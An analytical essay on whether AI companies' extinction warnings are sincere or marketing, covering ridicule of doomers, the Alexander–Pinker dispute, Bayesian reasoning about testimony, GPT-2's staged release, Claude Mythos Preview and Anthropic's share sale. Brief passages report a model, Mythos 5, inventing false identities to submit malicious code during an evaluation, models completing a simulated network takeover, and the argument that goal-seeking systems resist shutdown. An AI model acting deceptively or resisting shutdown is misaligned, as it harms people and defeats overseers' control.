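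Ridicule has a use here. Nobody can check an estimate of extinction against past cases, and anyone who respectfully debates whether the figure should be 10% or 20% has already conceded that such figures mean something. Ridicule avoids that concession. It also saves work, since anyone can invent a catastrophe in an afternoon and a careful refutation may take weeks. One SneerClub member kept asking where the claims of catastrophe met the burden of proof, which is a fair question even when put rudely.

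Ridicule can also help people who are new to a group's private vocabulary, by showing them that others have doubts too. Rationalists write at great length and use many terms of their own, such as the "paperclip maximiser", an imaginary AI that turns everything, including people, into paperclips because making them is its only goal. Newcomers can easily mistake fluency in such terms for knowledge, and suppose that they have no right to doubt until they have read everything. One newcomer to SneerClub was relieved to find it, having begun to fear that nobody else was sceptical. A former psychology student there had come to think that Yudkowsky was renaming ordinary ideas from cognitive psychology.

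### The case against ridicule

In a 1941 essay, C. S. Lewis objected to sneering because one must show that a man is wrong before explaining what led him to the error. He called the habit of skipping the first step "Bulverism", after Ezekiel Bulver, an invented character who discovers at the age of five that he need not refute a claim if he can say what made someone believe it.

The AI researcher Andrew Ng came close to sneering in his Halloween letter of 2024, The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom*. He opens by asking why well-informed people worry about "unrealistic dangers", which assumes the worries are mistaken before he explains why people hold them. He then lists incentives. Besides the familiar ones, favourable rules and investors' money, he says that frightening people wins attention, lets a company or a legislator play the saviour, and creates customers for firms that sell help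 with compliance. He also offers a psychological story in which somebody gives a mild warning, enjoys the praise, gives a stronger one, and then feels bound to be consistent.

All of this might be true of particular people. But Ng goes on to say that anyone's motives are hard to guess, so he prefers to argue about the effects of particular policies. He also declares his own loyalties, to the AI community and to open-source software. The advice to argue about effects is good, and it makes most of the letter irrelevant.

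A cruder version attacks people for their associates. The journalist Jesse Singal, in *Will AI Kill You?*, calls this the Weirdo Argument: many people who worry about AI are odd, and some live in unconventional ways in Berkeley, so there is no need to listen to them. Singal, who discloses that he donates to effective altruist causes, objects to a column in which Newport contrasted the rationalists with calmer authorities such as Jensen Huang. Huang runs Nvidia, which sells the chips that AI runs on, so few people have more to lose if the public becomes afraid of AI.

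Scorn from a real expert is harder to dismiss. Marcus Hutchins found the switch that slowed the WannaCry ransomware attack in 2017, so his opinion about containing hostile software deserves weight. In October 2026 he mocked Liron Shapira, host of the show Doom Debates. We have only Shapira's account of what happened, and he called Hutchins a clown in return. Shapira says in *Top Cybersecurity Expert Calls AI Doomers “F**king Stupid”* that Hutchins put words he had never said in quotation marks, declined to debate because he would "sooner watch paint dry", and blocked him. Hutchins later said he doubted that superintelligence was even physically possible, but his work on ransomware gives him no special authority on that question of physics and computation.

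Ridicule works as well against true beliefs as against false ones. Geologists once laughed at the idea that continents move. If members of a forum mock every warning about AI, their mockery doesn't help an onlooker tell a good warning from a bad one.

People who are sneered at tend to sneer back. In *De-sneering my life*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson studied the people who attacked him on SneerClub and concluded that they came across as "angry, depressed, pathetic". One of them had insulted the mathematician Michael Atiyah a few days after his death. Aaronson's disgust is understandable, but his attackers' anger or depression would not show that their criticisms of him were wrong.

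### Alexander and Pinker

The harshest exchange of 2026 was between two admirers of reason. One was Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist who had long scorned the fear of AI. Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) reproduced a passage in which he wrote that the rationalist and effective altruist communities had "jumped the shark" when they went from preventing malaria to planning a galaxy full of uploaded minds. He also argued that they pile one doubtful assumption on another. This is a serious objection, because if a conclusion depends on five independent steps and each is 80% likely, all five hold only about a third of the time.

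In September 2026 Alexander challenged Pinker on X to a public debate, complaining that Pinker had called people like him paranoid and preposterous. Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), saying that debates before an audience reward clever put-downs. He apologised for any offence and praised Alexander's integrity, but stood by "preposterous" as a description of most doomer scenarios. He said that attacking an idea is different from attacking a person. But Alexander had complained about attacks on people, accusing Pinker of making or promoting claims that people fear AI because they are male, or that nobody should trust them because of their unconventional lifestyles.

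Alexander soon replied with a letter of his own. He called Pinker's public writing on AI "dishonorable" and said that he had proposed a debate only because Californian law forbids duels. He wanted to read Pinker's words back to him on a stage, ask "Really? Really?" after each sentence, and watch him squirm. But years earlier, in an essay quoted on Stafforini's page *Steven Pinker*, Alexander had told readers who had lost respect for Pinker over AI that respect was irrelevant. He said they should treat Pinker as a black box that produces arguments, and evaluate the arguments.

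After venting, Alexander did evaluate Pinker's arguments. Pinker had said that intelligence is not a single quantity that one can extrapolate from animals to people to superintelligence, because any mechanism is good at some problems and bad at others. Alexander answered that each generation of OpenAI's models had been better than the last at nearly everything. He cited research by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto in which a single factor explained about 80% of the variation in models' benchmark scores. In 2022 Pinker had also doubted that larger models would overcome the failures of GPT-3, which could not reliably add one trophy to two, but GPT-4 could do this. This evidence doesn't prove that progress will continue past human ability, but Alexander is right that Pinker needs to give a reason for expecting it to stop at any particular point.

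Alexander also cited a 2017 spoof paper by Garfinkel and his co-authors. *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* argues that no machine could ever be larger than a human, because size has many dimensions and a thing can be long but thin. A cruise ship is larger than a person, so the conclusion is false. The spoof isn't a sneer, because it shows that an argument of the same form as Pinker's leads to a false conclusion. Pinker can answer it by showing that intelligence differs from size in the relevant way.

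Pinker (2026) replied at great length in November in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*. He took the title from Tom Lehrer's comic song about nuclear war and headed his first part "Really? Really?" He noted that Alexander put the odds of extinction between one in five and one in three, which made it likelier than Marco Rubio winning the next Republican nomination. A few days later, Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, awarded points to both men in Rand's voice, including one to Pinker for calling such estimates "moods with decimal points". The men's tone obscures some agreement, since, as Robbins also observed, both think AI is dangerous, both want regulation and neither wants a ban.

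### Arguments and testimony

The genetic fallacy is judging a claim false because of where it came from or who gains by it. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake biting its own tail. Daydreams are a poor guide to chemistry, but other chemists tested the structure, and it held up.

Chemists could ignore Kekulé's daydream because they could do the experiments. Anyone who had only his word for it would have had good reason to ask how he came by the idea. A speaker's motive makes no difference to an argument, because the listener can inspect the reasons given. But testimony asks the listener to take the speaker's word, so it matters a good deal whether the speaker would have said the same thing if it were false.

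Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares rely on this distinction in *Isn’t this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They say that we can't find out whether AI will kill us by arguing about "the schemes of corporate executives", because those schemes have no bearing on how smart machines would behave. The danger may be real whether or not talking about it is profitable. They allow that we can learn "a little" from the profit about how far to trust the executives.

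This is a correct reply to anyone who thinks the commercial-interest charge refutes the case for risk. Yudkowsky and Soares add that they were warning against the race before these companies existed. By their account, they told Altman and Musk that founding OpenAI seemed foolish, and later advised Amodei against his push to build ever larger models.

But most people can't follow the advice to look into the technology itself. Anyone can think through the claim that a system with a goal has reason to avoid being switched off, but members of the public have to take somebody's word for whether real systems pursue goals persistently enough to act on that reason. Even specialists often have to. Singal points out that when OpenAI let METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigate the attack on Hugging Face, it sharply limited what METR could examine. The public had to trust METR, which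 had to trust OpenAI about the rest.

Yudkowsky and Soares use testimony themselves. After asking readers to judge the arguments, they mention a Nobel laureate, the most cited living scientist, the late Pope, hundreds of nervous researchers, and Lina Khan, who, as head of the US Federal Trade Commission, put the chance that AI kills everyone at perhaps 15%. Citing witnesses is legitimate, but it entitles a critic to ask what each witness knows and stands to gain.

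They also argue that the executives play the danger down. In 2015 Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Before Congress in 2023, they say, he left this out and spoke of privacy, children's safety, accuracy, disinformation, cybersecurity and the economy. This counts against the idea that he advertises doom at every opportunity. But it does little to make him more credible, because it also gives a sceptic reason to think that he adjusts his warnings to his audience.

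### An illustrative calculation

A probability example with invented figures shows how much a speaker's motive should matter. Suppose a listener initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the danger is serious. Among 1,000 possible worlds that fit what she knows, the danger is serious in 200 and not in the other 800.

The first speaker is an executive. He would warn with probability 0.9 if the danger were serious and, because warnings are good for business, 0.6 if it were not. He therefore warns in 180 of the 200 dangerous worlds and 480 of the 800 others. The listener hears his warning, so she is in one of those 660 worlds. Since 180 of them are dangerous, her belief that the danger is serious rises from 20% to about 27%.

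Suppose she instead hears a disinterested researcher, who would also warn with probability 0.9 if the danger were serious, but only 0.2 if it were not. The researcher warns in 180 dangerous worlds and 160 others, so her belief that the danger is serious rises to about 53%. If an executive would warn either way, his warning rules out no worlds and her belief stays at 20%.

| Speaker | Warns if the danger is serious | Warns if it is not | Belief after the warning |
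|---|---|---|---|
| Executive with something to gain | 0.9 | 0.6 | about 27% |
| Disinterested researcher | 0.9 | 0.2 | about 53% |
| Executive who warns either way | 1 | 1 | 20% |

The general rule is Bayes' theorem. If *p* is the initial probability that the danger is serious, *a* is the chance of a warning if it is serious, and *b* is the chance of a warning if it is not, then the probability after a warning is *pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*).

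None of the executives' warnings in the table lowers the listener's belief in the danger. An executive's vested interest makes the warning uninformative, so it leaves her belief unchanged. To treat a warning as evidence against the danger, she would have to think the executive was more likely to warn when there was no danger. The conclusion that people should "discount" the warnings is therefore sound if it means giving executives' words little weight, but not if it means believing that AI is safe.

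The same reasoning applies to people who reassure. Suppose that a chip seller would call AI safe with probability 0.9 if it were and 0.8 if it were not. His reassurance lowers the listener's belief that AI is dangerous only from 20% to about 18%. The first executive's silence would lower it from 20% to about 6%, because he keeps quiet in just 20 of the dangerous worlds and in 320 of the others.

A sincere speaker can still be a poor witness. In the column that Singal criticised, Newport argued that apocalyptic talk from AI leaders doesn't mean they have seen evidence the rest of us haven't, because rationalists always talk about AI this way. This would be the genetic fallacy if used as an objection to the case for risk, but it is a reasonable comment on testimony. Suppose an honest researcher has nothing to gain, but their friends all expect catastrophe, and they would warn with probability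 0.7 even if the danger were not serious. That warning raises the listener's belief only to about 24%, less than the self-interested executive's warning did.

If a second disinterested researcher independently reached the same view, the listener's belief would rise from 53% to about 84%, but it would stay at 53% if the second had merely adopted the first's view. The hundreds of worried researchers are therefore strong evidence only to the extent that they reached their views independently, and many of them read the same websites and work for the same few companies.

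## Models held back as too dangerous: GPT-2 and Claude Mythos

When a company calls a model too dangerous to release, others eventually test the model and can check the claim. Two such cases often come up when people argue that fear sells AI. OpenAI released the language model GPT-2 in stages during 2019, and Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but let only selected organisations use it. The sales version of the commercial-interest charge assumes that a product's power attracts more buyers than its danger deters, and these cases give some idea of whether it does.

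OpenAI worried that GPT-2 would be used for fake news and spam, and Anthropic worried that Claude Mythos would be used for hacking. Neither company was warning of extinction. Each case raises three separate questions: whether the danger was real, whether the announcement brought attention, and whether holding the model back cost the company revenue.

### GPT-2

OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. Given an opening sentence, the model could continue for several paragraphs in fluent English, although it sometimes described fires burning under water. OpenAI announced it in *Better language models and their implications* (February 2019), but published only a much smaller version. The company withheld the full trained model, the training data and the training code because it feared that people would use the model to write misleading news articles, impersonate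 others, fill social media with abuse, and automate spam and phishing.

The announcement was more tentative than its reputation suggests. OpenAI called the decision an experiment, wrote that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today", and acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the work. OpenAI hoped to limit how many did so at first and give people time to discuss the risks.

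In May OpenAI adopted what it called staged release, publishing larger versions at intervals and watching how people used each one. A model's size is its number of parameters, the internal values that training adjusts.

| 2019 | Largest version published | Share of the full model | What else OpenAI did or reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | 8% | Gave its reasons for withholding the rest |
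| May | 355 million | 23% | Shared larger versions privately with research partners |
| August | 774 million | 50% | Had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 100% | Reported no strong evidence of misuse |

Meanwhile, outside researchers studied how convincing the model was. In August OpenAI reported that 72% of one group of readers had found GPT-2's articles credible, against 83% for real ones from the New York Times, though a person had picked the samples. OpenAI said such results made it more cautious. By November, readers had given the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, barely more than the 6.72 they gave the August version, so releasing the full model seemed to add little danger.

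OpenAI published the full model on 5 November (Synced, 2019). It had found people discussing the use of GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no actual instances. But researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies had shown that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of GPT-2's text, which the company thought was too low a rate to rely on the detector alone. It also conceded that it couldn't know of every threat.

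### False alarm or fire drill

In The Straits Times' *AI’s doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing*, the columnist Parmy Olson wrote that OpenAI eventually distributed the software "and nothing happened", except that people grew more curious about the company. As far as anyone could see, little did happen, which could be because GPT-2 was never very dangerous or because the delay gave people time to prepare. It is hard to give the delay much credit, since several groups had replicated the model by August and the chip company Nvidia had trained one more than five times as large. GPT-2 therefore probably posed a real but small danger.

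According to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), the announcement suddenly brought OpenAI to public attention, and some researchers dismissed it as a publicity stunt. EFF, a digital rights group, pointed out that OpenAI had let a few journalists use the full model before publication while refusing it to academics. One resulting headline was "Brace for the robot apocalypse". EFF also complained that OpenAI had listed risks in bullet points without rigorously assessing them. These are the best grounds for suspicion in the GPT-2 case, because a laboratory that wanted only to be careful could have briefed experts before the press.

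EFF also objected to OpenAI's phrase "responsible disclosure". In computer security, this means keeping quiet about a flaw until the software's maker has fixed it. A software maker can't fix people's willingness to believe fake news, so it was unclear what OpenAI was waiting for.

Defenders valued the decision to withhold GPT-2 as practice. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* argued that research could progress sustainably only if people considered how others might misuse a model before releasing it. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told MIT Technology Review that the field would need many historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that somebody had to create them. On this view, withholding GPT-2 was useful even if the model wasn't dangerous. OpenAI did call the decision an experiment, though few newspaper readers would have learned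 that from the headlines.

Other researchers liked the idea better than how OpenAI applied it. Vanya Cohen, who had built a copy of GPT-2, said that withholding the model mainly slowed work on countermeasures, because such models were the best tools for detecting text they generate. Chip Huyen of Nvidia thought a staged release wasn't particularly useful for a model so easy to copy, but might set a precedent. Oren Etzioni, whose Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence released its own model in stages, applauded the intent but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

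Holding GPT-2 back cost OpenAI little or nothing in sales, because it wasn't yet selling language models. Researchers usually gave such models away, as Google had done with BERT a few months earlier. OpenAI may even have gained recruits, since its February and November announcements both end by mentioning that it was hiring. So nobody can point to lost revenue as evidence that OpenAI was sincere.

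### Claude Mythos Preview

Dario Amodei was one of the seven people who wrote the GPT-2 announcement. Seven years later his company, Anthropic, made a much stronger claim. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 7 April, it said that AI models could now surpass "all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting software flaws. It said that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another, in the video software FFmpeg, was in a line of code that automated tests had reached five million times without detecting it.

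Anthropic did not plan to put Mythos Preview on general sale. Through Project Glasswing it gave access to 11 launch partners, among them Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They were meant to find and fix flaws before attackers had comparable models. Anthropic promised up to $100 million of free use and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. It did not rule out selling models of this class later, but said it would first have to develop safeguards that blocked their most dangerous outputs.

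The announcement immediately prompted the Dutch government's cybersecurity centre to advise organisations to repair known flaws faster, as Techzine's *Dutch government warns against controversial Anthropic Mythos model* reported. This was unusual for a product launch because the advice went to people who couldn't buy the product.

Olson saw a marketing strategy in this. She called fear "the ultimate sales pitch" and noted that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares. But she also found the company's evidence unsettling, and said that without insight into the model, it was hard to judge how far the warnings were scaremongering.

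Outsiders had good reason to want more information. A count of vulnerabilities is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the model's reports were false alarms, because a person has to investigate each one. Anthropic's announcement didn't include that rate. Anthropic also couldn't publish most of what Mythos had found, since details of an unrepaired flaw would help attackers. According to TechRadar's *Mythos enters the chat*, an opinion piece by a director at the technology firm Advania UK, Anthropic could disclose only about 1% of the findings. Such secrecy would be sensible if the claims were true, but it would also make any exaggeration harder to detect.

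### What the testers found

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, tried Mythos Preview on a simulated attack called "The Last Ones". The attacker starts with access to a company's network and has to complete 32 steps, from surveying the machines to taking over the whole network. The institute estimates that the attack would take a human expert 20 hours. In April, the institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that the model had completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, the first model to do so. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

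In May the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the same attack, "The Last Ones", in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, which the earlier version had failed to finish. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts. With only ten attempts each, luck alone could account for the difference between three successes and six.

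These results confirm that Mythos Preview could carry out a long attack without human help, but the simulated networks had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. The institute said it couldn't tell whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system. It had also told the model to attack, so the tests concern what a malicious user could do with Mythos and have little bearing on whether an AI might turn against people unprompted.

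Some sceptics argued that GPT-5.5 scored about as well as Mythos on many tests and had launched without causing a catastrophe. The research organisation Epoch AI examined this argument in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It explained that several comparisons had used an early version of Mythos, weaker than the one Anthropic gave its partners, and that some tests had become too easy to separate the two models. It combined about fifteen tests and concluded that Mythos was roughly seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a range of 3 to 13 months. These tests mostly measured exploit development, which means turning a known flaw into a working attack.

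Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos was much better than its predecessors at finding flaws. The number of high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities recorded at 21 organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing had also paid for a lot of searching, and an older model might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget.

The curl project, a widely used code library for transferring data, was a harder test because its maintainers had reportedly searched it with several AI tools before Mythos. Mythos found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw "no evidence" that it found problems to any higher degree than earlier tools had. The maintainers did consider four false alarms a small number, and the internet company Cloudflare also reported few.

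So the danger was real, although Anthropic's announcement overstated how exceptional Mythos was at finding flaws. Attackers had already done serious damage with weaker models. Between November 2025 and February 2026, somebody used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's Claude Code to break into at least nine Mexican government organisations and steal millions of records, according to the TechRadar article. In November 2026, Switzerland confirmed its first five cyberattacks that used AI agents, four of which succeeded, according to The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026). These attacks support the general warning, but they don't show how much harm Anthropic prevented by limiting Mythos Preview to a few dozen organisations.

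### On sale nine weeks later

On 9 June Anthropic put Fable 5, a model of the same class, on general sale. *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026) reported that if a customer asks for something in a high-risk area such as biology or cybersecurity, the system blocks Fable 5's response, and in most cases a less powerful model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic said that at least 95% of sessions never needed this substitution. It released a more restricted model, Mythos 5, at the same time, but only to vetted partners.

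To a suspicious reader, this looks like a sales campaign in two stages, with an alarming preview in April and a product launch in June, just over a week after Anthropic confidentially filed to sell shares. But Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Anthropic had said at the preview that wider access would depend on safeguards. Anthropic also continued to restrict the abilities it had warned about. When it released Fable 5.1 to everyone in September, Mythos 5.1 was still available only to vetted partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). If the restriction had been only a way to launch a product, Anthropic could have dropped it once the product was on sale.

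During an evaluation by the AI Security Institute in July, the restricted model Mythos 5 invented false identities and used them to submit malicious code on GitHub, a website where programmers share their work. Arghire (2026), in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack*, reported that Anthropic called this behaviour severe. This is some evidence that Anthropic's caution was justified, though it concerns a later model than the one the company withheld in April.

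The American government soon interrupted the general sale. On 12 June it ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it could comply only by switching off both models for every customer. Officials cited national security but gave no details. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reported on 1 July that Fable 5 was available again worldwide. Nobody has shown that Anthropic's warnings led to the order. But if such warnings make officials more willing to suspend a product, anyone who calls them a sales pitch should take that risk into account.

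### Did restraint cost Anthropic anything?

Defenders of the AI companies argue that withholding a product is evidence that the warnings are sincere, because the firm gives up sales. The argument is stronger for Anthropic than for OpenAI in 2019, because Anthropic had paying customers. For nine weeks most of them couldn't buy a Mythos-class model, and some may have gone to OpenAI for GPT-5.5. There seems to be no public estimate of the revenue Anthropic lost.

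The $100 million of free use is a poor measure of the sacrifice. Anthropic presumably valued it at list price, which is more than the model costs to run. Once the free use ran out, participants were to pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens (a token is a short chunk of text), five times the price of Opus 4.8. A high price may reflect high running costs, scarcity, or both. A company short of computing power would also give up less by restricting access, since it couldn't have served everyone anyway.

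Restricted access can raise demand. Other large companies could see from the list of partners that Apple, Google and JPMorganChase thought the model worth having, and the partnerships gave Anthropic a way into organisations that might later spend heavily on other products. If enough customers then bought Fable 5 because of what they had heard about Mythos, the extra sales could have made up for the revenue lost during the nine weeks of restricted access. Testing this would require knowing how fast sales would have grown after an ordinary launch, and critics have no more evidence about that than defenders do.

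### The psychology of warnings

In *Forbidden Fruit Versus Tainted Fruit* (1996), the psychologists Brad Bushman and Angela Stack tested whether warning labels make people want to watch violent programmes more. Students read descriptions of violent programmes and rated how much they wanted to watch them. Some descriptions carried a label warning about the violence, some had a label that only stated that there was violence, and some had no label. The warning made the programmes more attractive. The usual explanation is reactance, the tendency to want something more when somebody seems to be restricting your freedom to have it.

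This gives critics some support, but not much. The students were reporting their interest in an evening's entertainment and risked very little by ignoring the label, while a company buying software has budgets, lawyers and a security department. The experiments do suggest a fair test, which is to compare Anthropic's warning with the equivalent of the plain label, an announcement that gave Mythos's test scores without any alarm. The warning helped sales only if it attracted more customers than the scores alone would have, and nobody has made that comparison.

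Olson relies instead on studies going back to the 1940s, which she says show that people argue more persuasively when they admit the weaknesses of their case, especially to educated or sceptical audiences. She doesn't name them, but the best known is one that Carl Hovland, Arthur Lumsdaine and Fred Sheffield carried out for the American army in 1945. Soldiers heard a talk arguing that the war against Japan would last a long time. One version gave only the arguments for this view, and the other also mentioned arguments against it. Overall the two versions worked about equally well. The version with both sides did better among men who had initially disagreed and among those who had finished high school, while the one-sided version did better among men who already agreed and those with less schooling.

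The finding fits Anthropic's warning about Mythos poorly, even though people who buy software for large companies are probably both educated and sceptical. The two-sided talk included facts that counted against its own conclusion, whereas Anthropic's warning is a reason to believe that Mythos is powerful. Anthropic would have admitted a weakness if it had said that the model raises false alarms or that an older one might do nearly as well. The army study fits Altman better, since an executive who tells the Senate that AI could "go quite wrong" may well make his listeners trust him more.

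The companies' paid advertising also gives little sign that they expect fear to sell to ordinary customers. In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026), a professor of communication at Boston College, argues that doomsday talk is part of selling AI, "intentional or not". Yet the themes he found in more than seventy television commercials for AI included entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency.

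Fear might sell Mythos in particular for a simpler reason. The burning pickup trucks in Newport's comparison mainly endanger the people who buy them, whereas a hacking tool endangers everyone whose software has flaws, and a company can reduce its own risk by using the tool to find those flaws before an attacker does. The more frightening Mythos seems, the more a bank has to gain from joining Project Glasswing. A warning of extinction doesn't give the bank that reason to buy, because being a customer wouldn't protect it.

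## Warnings and investors: from a resignation to Anthropic's share sale

Buying Anthropic shares doesn't protect anyone from extinction either, so if talk of extinction attracts investors, it must be by making them expect larger profits. Anthropic's share sale in November 2026 is the clearest test of this so far, because about ten weeks earlier its own researchers had publicly warned that AI might kill everyone.

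### Coxon's resignation

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, announced on X that he had resigned. He accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Axios reported that his post had over 110 million views within days. Coxon also anticipated the charge that such warnings serve commercial interests. He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and added, "This is not a marketing stunt", a line Serazio quotes.

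Evan Hubinger, who still led alignment research at Anthropic, backed him almost immediately. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans," he wrote, and put the odds of extinction within a decade at over 10%. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, also agreed publicly.

Anthropic responded that it had always been open about AI bringing both enormous benefits and unprecedented risks, according to Dnews' Greek report *Πώς θα μπορούσε η Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη να μας αφανίσει;*. It added that the world would benefit if the industry found a lawful and verifiable way to agree on its pace. Constantin (2026) reported in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* that other AI researchers supported the warning and that the Pentagon rejected it.

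Anthropic was then weeks away from a share sale that might value it at $2 trillion. Axios noted that many people therefore took Hubinger's post for either a disastrous gaffe or calculated fear marketing. A gaffe would hurt the company financially, whereas marketing is meant to help it.

### A sales pitch or a blunder

The left-wing outlet Zeteo published two essays on the subject. In the first, Nate Soares of MIRI argued that the threat was real. The Canadian technology critic Paris Marx replied the next day in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* (Marx 2026), which compared the feared takeover to the plot of a science fiction film and advised readers not to trust the industry's account of its own future. According to the essay's subheading, stories of rogue AI "generate press and impress potential investors", and the environmental damage done by the companies is a greater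 threat. Richard Seymour's essay in Jacobin, published the same day as Marx's, grants that Coxon was sincere.

People on the right and in business made similar charges. Allum Bokhari, in the right-wing outlet Breitbart, pointed to the timing, as did a Swedish business columnist in Dagens PS's *Domedagen är AI-branschens bästa säljargument* ("Doomsday is the AI industry's best sales argument"). The columnist found it suspicious that a farewell post from an account that had hardly posted before reached 140 million views, and joked that it had sponsors. He also thought the precision of Hubinger's 10% was itself the sales pitch, because it reminded him of analysts' target prices for shares. In August 2025 a Swedish financial site listed the 44 shares with the most room to rise to their target prices, 59% on average. A year later none had reached its target, and the group had fallen 6%.

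The comparison with target prices is a good reason to distrust the figure of 10%, but not to think that Hubinger chose it to sell shares. The timing does not prove much either. Any warning between 1 June, when Anthropic filed its first, confidential papers, and 19 November, when it began trading, came shortly before a share sale. People who have given the same warning for years will inevitably give it at some convenient moments. American securities law also limits how a company may promote its shares while preparing to sell them, which would have made a staged resignation a legal risk.

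An advertisement is better evidence of deliberate promotion. Landymore (2026), in *New Anthropic Ad Implies AI Could Kill Us All*, described a commercial that Anthropic released that July about asking the "hard questions" about AI. The commercials that Serazio studied mostly had more cheerful themes. But a company that pays for an advertisement presumably expects to gain by it, so Anthropic evidently thought that being seen to worry was good for its image. This doesn't show that investors will pay more for a company whose researchers expect extinction.

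Serazio himself thinks a warning can be both an alarm and an advertisement, because if AI can wipe out civilisation, "it can surely handle some work emails on your behalf". The inference is weak. Coxon and Hubinger were worried about systems that people can't control, and an assistant that ignores its instructions is a poor choice for handling emails. Their warning makes the product sound powerful but unreliable, and an employer needs both power and reliability.

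The newsletter Big Technology took the opposite view from Marx. It argued that AI was already unpopular in the United States and that politicians were using the researchers' warnings to call for hearings and pauses. A pause would slow the companies just when they needed to grow fast to justify their valuations, so the warnings might "dent the IPO momentum" (an IPO, or initial public offering, is a company's first sale of shares to the public). It concluded that the warnings, if they were marketing, were a massive failure. Its writer also criticized the warnings, calling the percentages guesswork and pointing out that people who denounce AI companies can expect podcast appearances, book deals and jobs with lobby groups.

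After the resignation, Sanders promised his bill to ban superintelligence. David Sacks, who had long accused Anthropic of exploiting safety fears for political advantage, said the share sale "must be paused" until somebody had investigated Coxon's claims, according to DMNews' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026). If Anthropic had planned the warning to help the sale, it had given one of its best-connected opponents a reason to stop the sale.

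A company's public warnings can also cost it money in court, because they are obvious evidence of what it knew. Moran (2026), in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, reported that a coalition of advocacy organisations is suing Anthropic and other developers for knowingly building models capable of catastrophic harm.

But the costs of a pause, which Big Technology cites, count against the intent claim only if Anthropic foresaw them, because a marketing campaign can fail. To count against the effect claim, they must have outweighed whatever the warnings brought in. Big Technology's argument also applies better to Anthropic than to Coxon, who had given up equity by leaving and had no reason to care whether the sale went well.

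### The risk factor

Anthropic published its plans for the share sale on 26 October. A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must first file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that oversees the stock market. Most of the statement is the prospectus, which describes the company and its shares to buyers. The law requires the company to include whatever makes the shares a risky investment, and lawyers call each item a "risk factor". If the company leaves out something important and the shares later lose value, buyers can sue.

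In a risk factor that became famous, Anthropic wrote that people inside and outside the company had raised concerns that sufficiently advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The full sentence, which DMNews reproduces, concerns systems that developers build or run without appropriate safeguards. It mentions in particular systems that are misused, copied or turned into weapons, or that act with a high degree of autonomy. Anthropic reported other people's concerns without giving its own forecast. It then explained, as risk disclosures must, that these risks could "adversely affect our business, financial condition, and results of operations", a phrase that TechRadar's *Anthropic’s $2 trillion IPO warns of ‘self-preserving’ AI and data center backlash* quoted with amusement.

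According to Mint, the risk factors took up 93 of the filing's 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's. Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* that they ran to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 when Meta went public. But most of the text covers ordinary business risks, such as losing staff or buying too little computing power. Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that long lists of risks are common.

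Some commentators think the filing makes the warning more credible. The State of AI, a small website, argued that Anthropic had risked nothing by talking about existential risk for five years and had used it to stand out as the careful laboratory, whereas it is legally liable for what it says in a prospectus. This is true, but the legal pressure mostly favors disclosure, because shareholders would find it much harder to sue over a danger that the company described and that never arrived than over one it concealed. After Hubinger's post, Anthropic's lawyers would have wanted the sentence in the prospectus whether or not any executive believed it.

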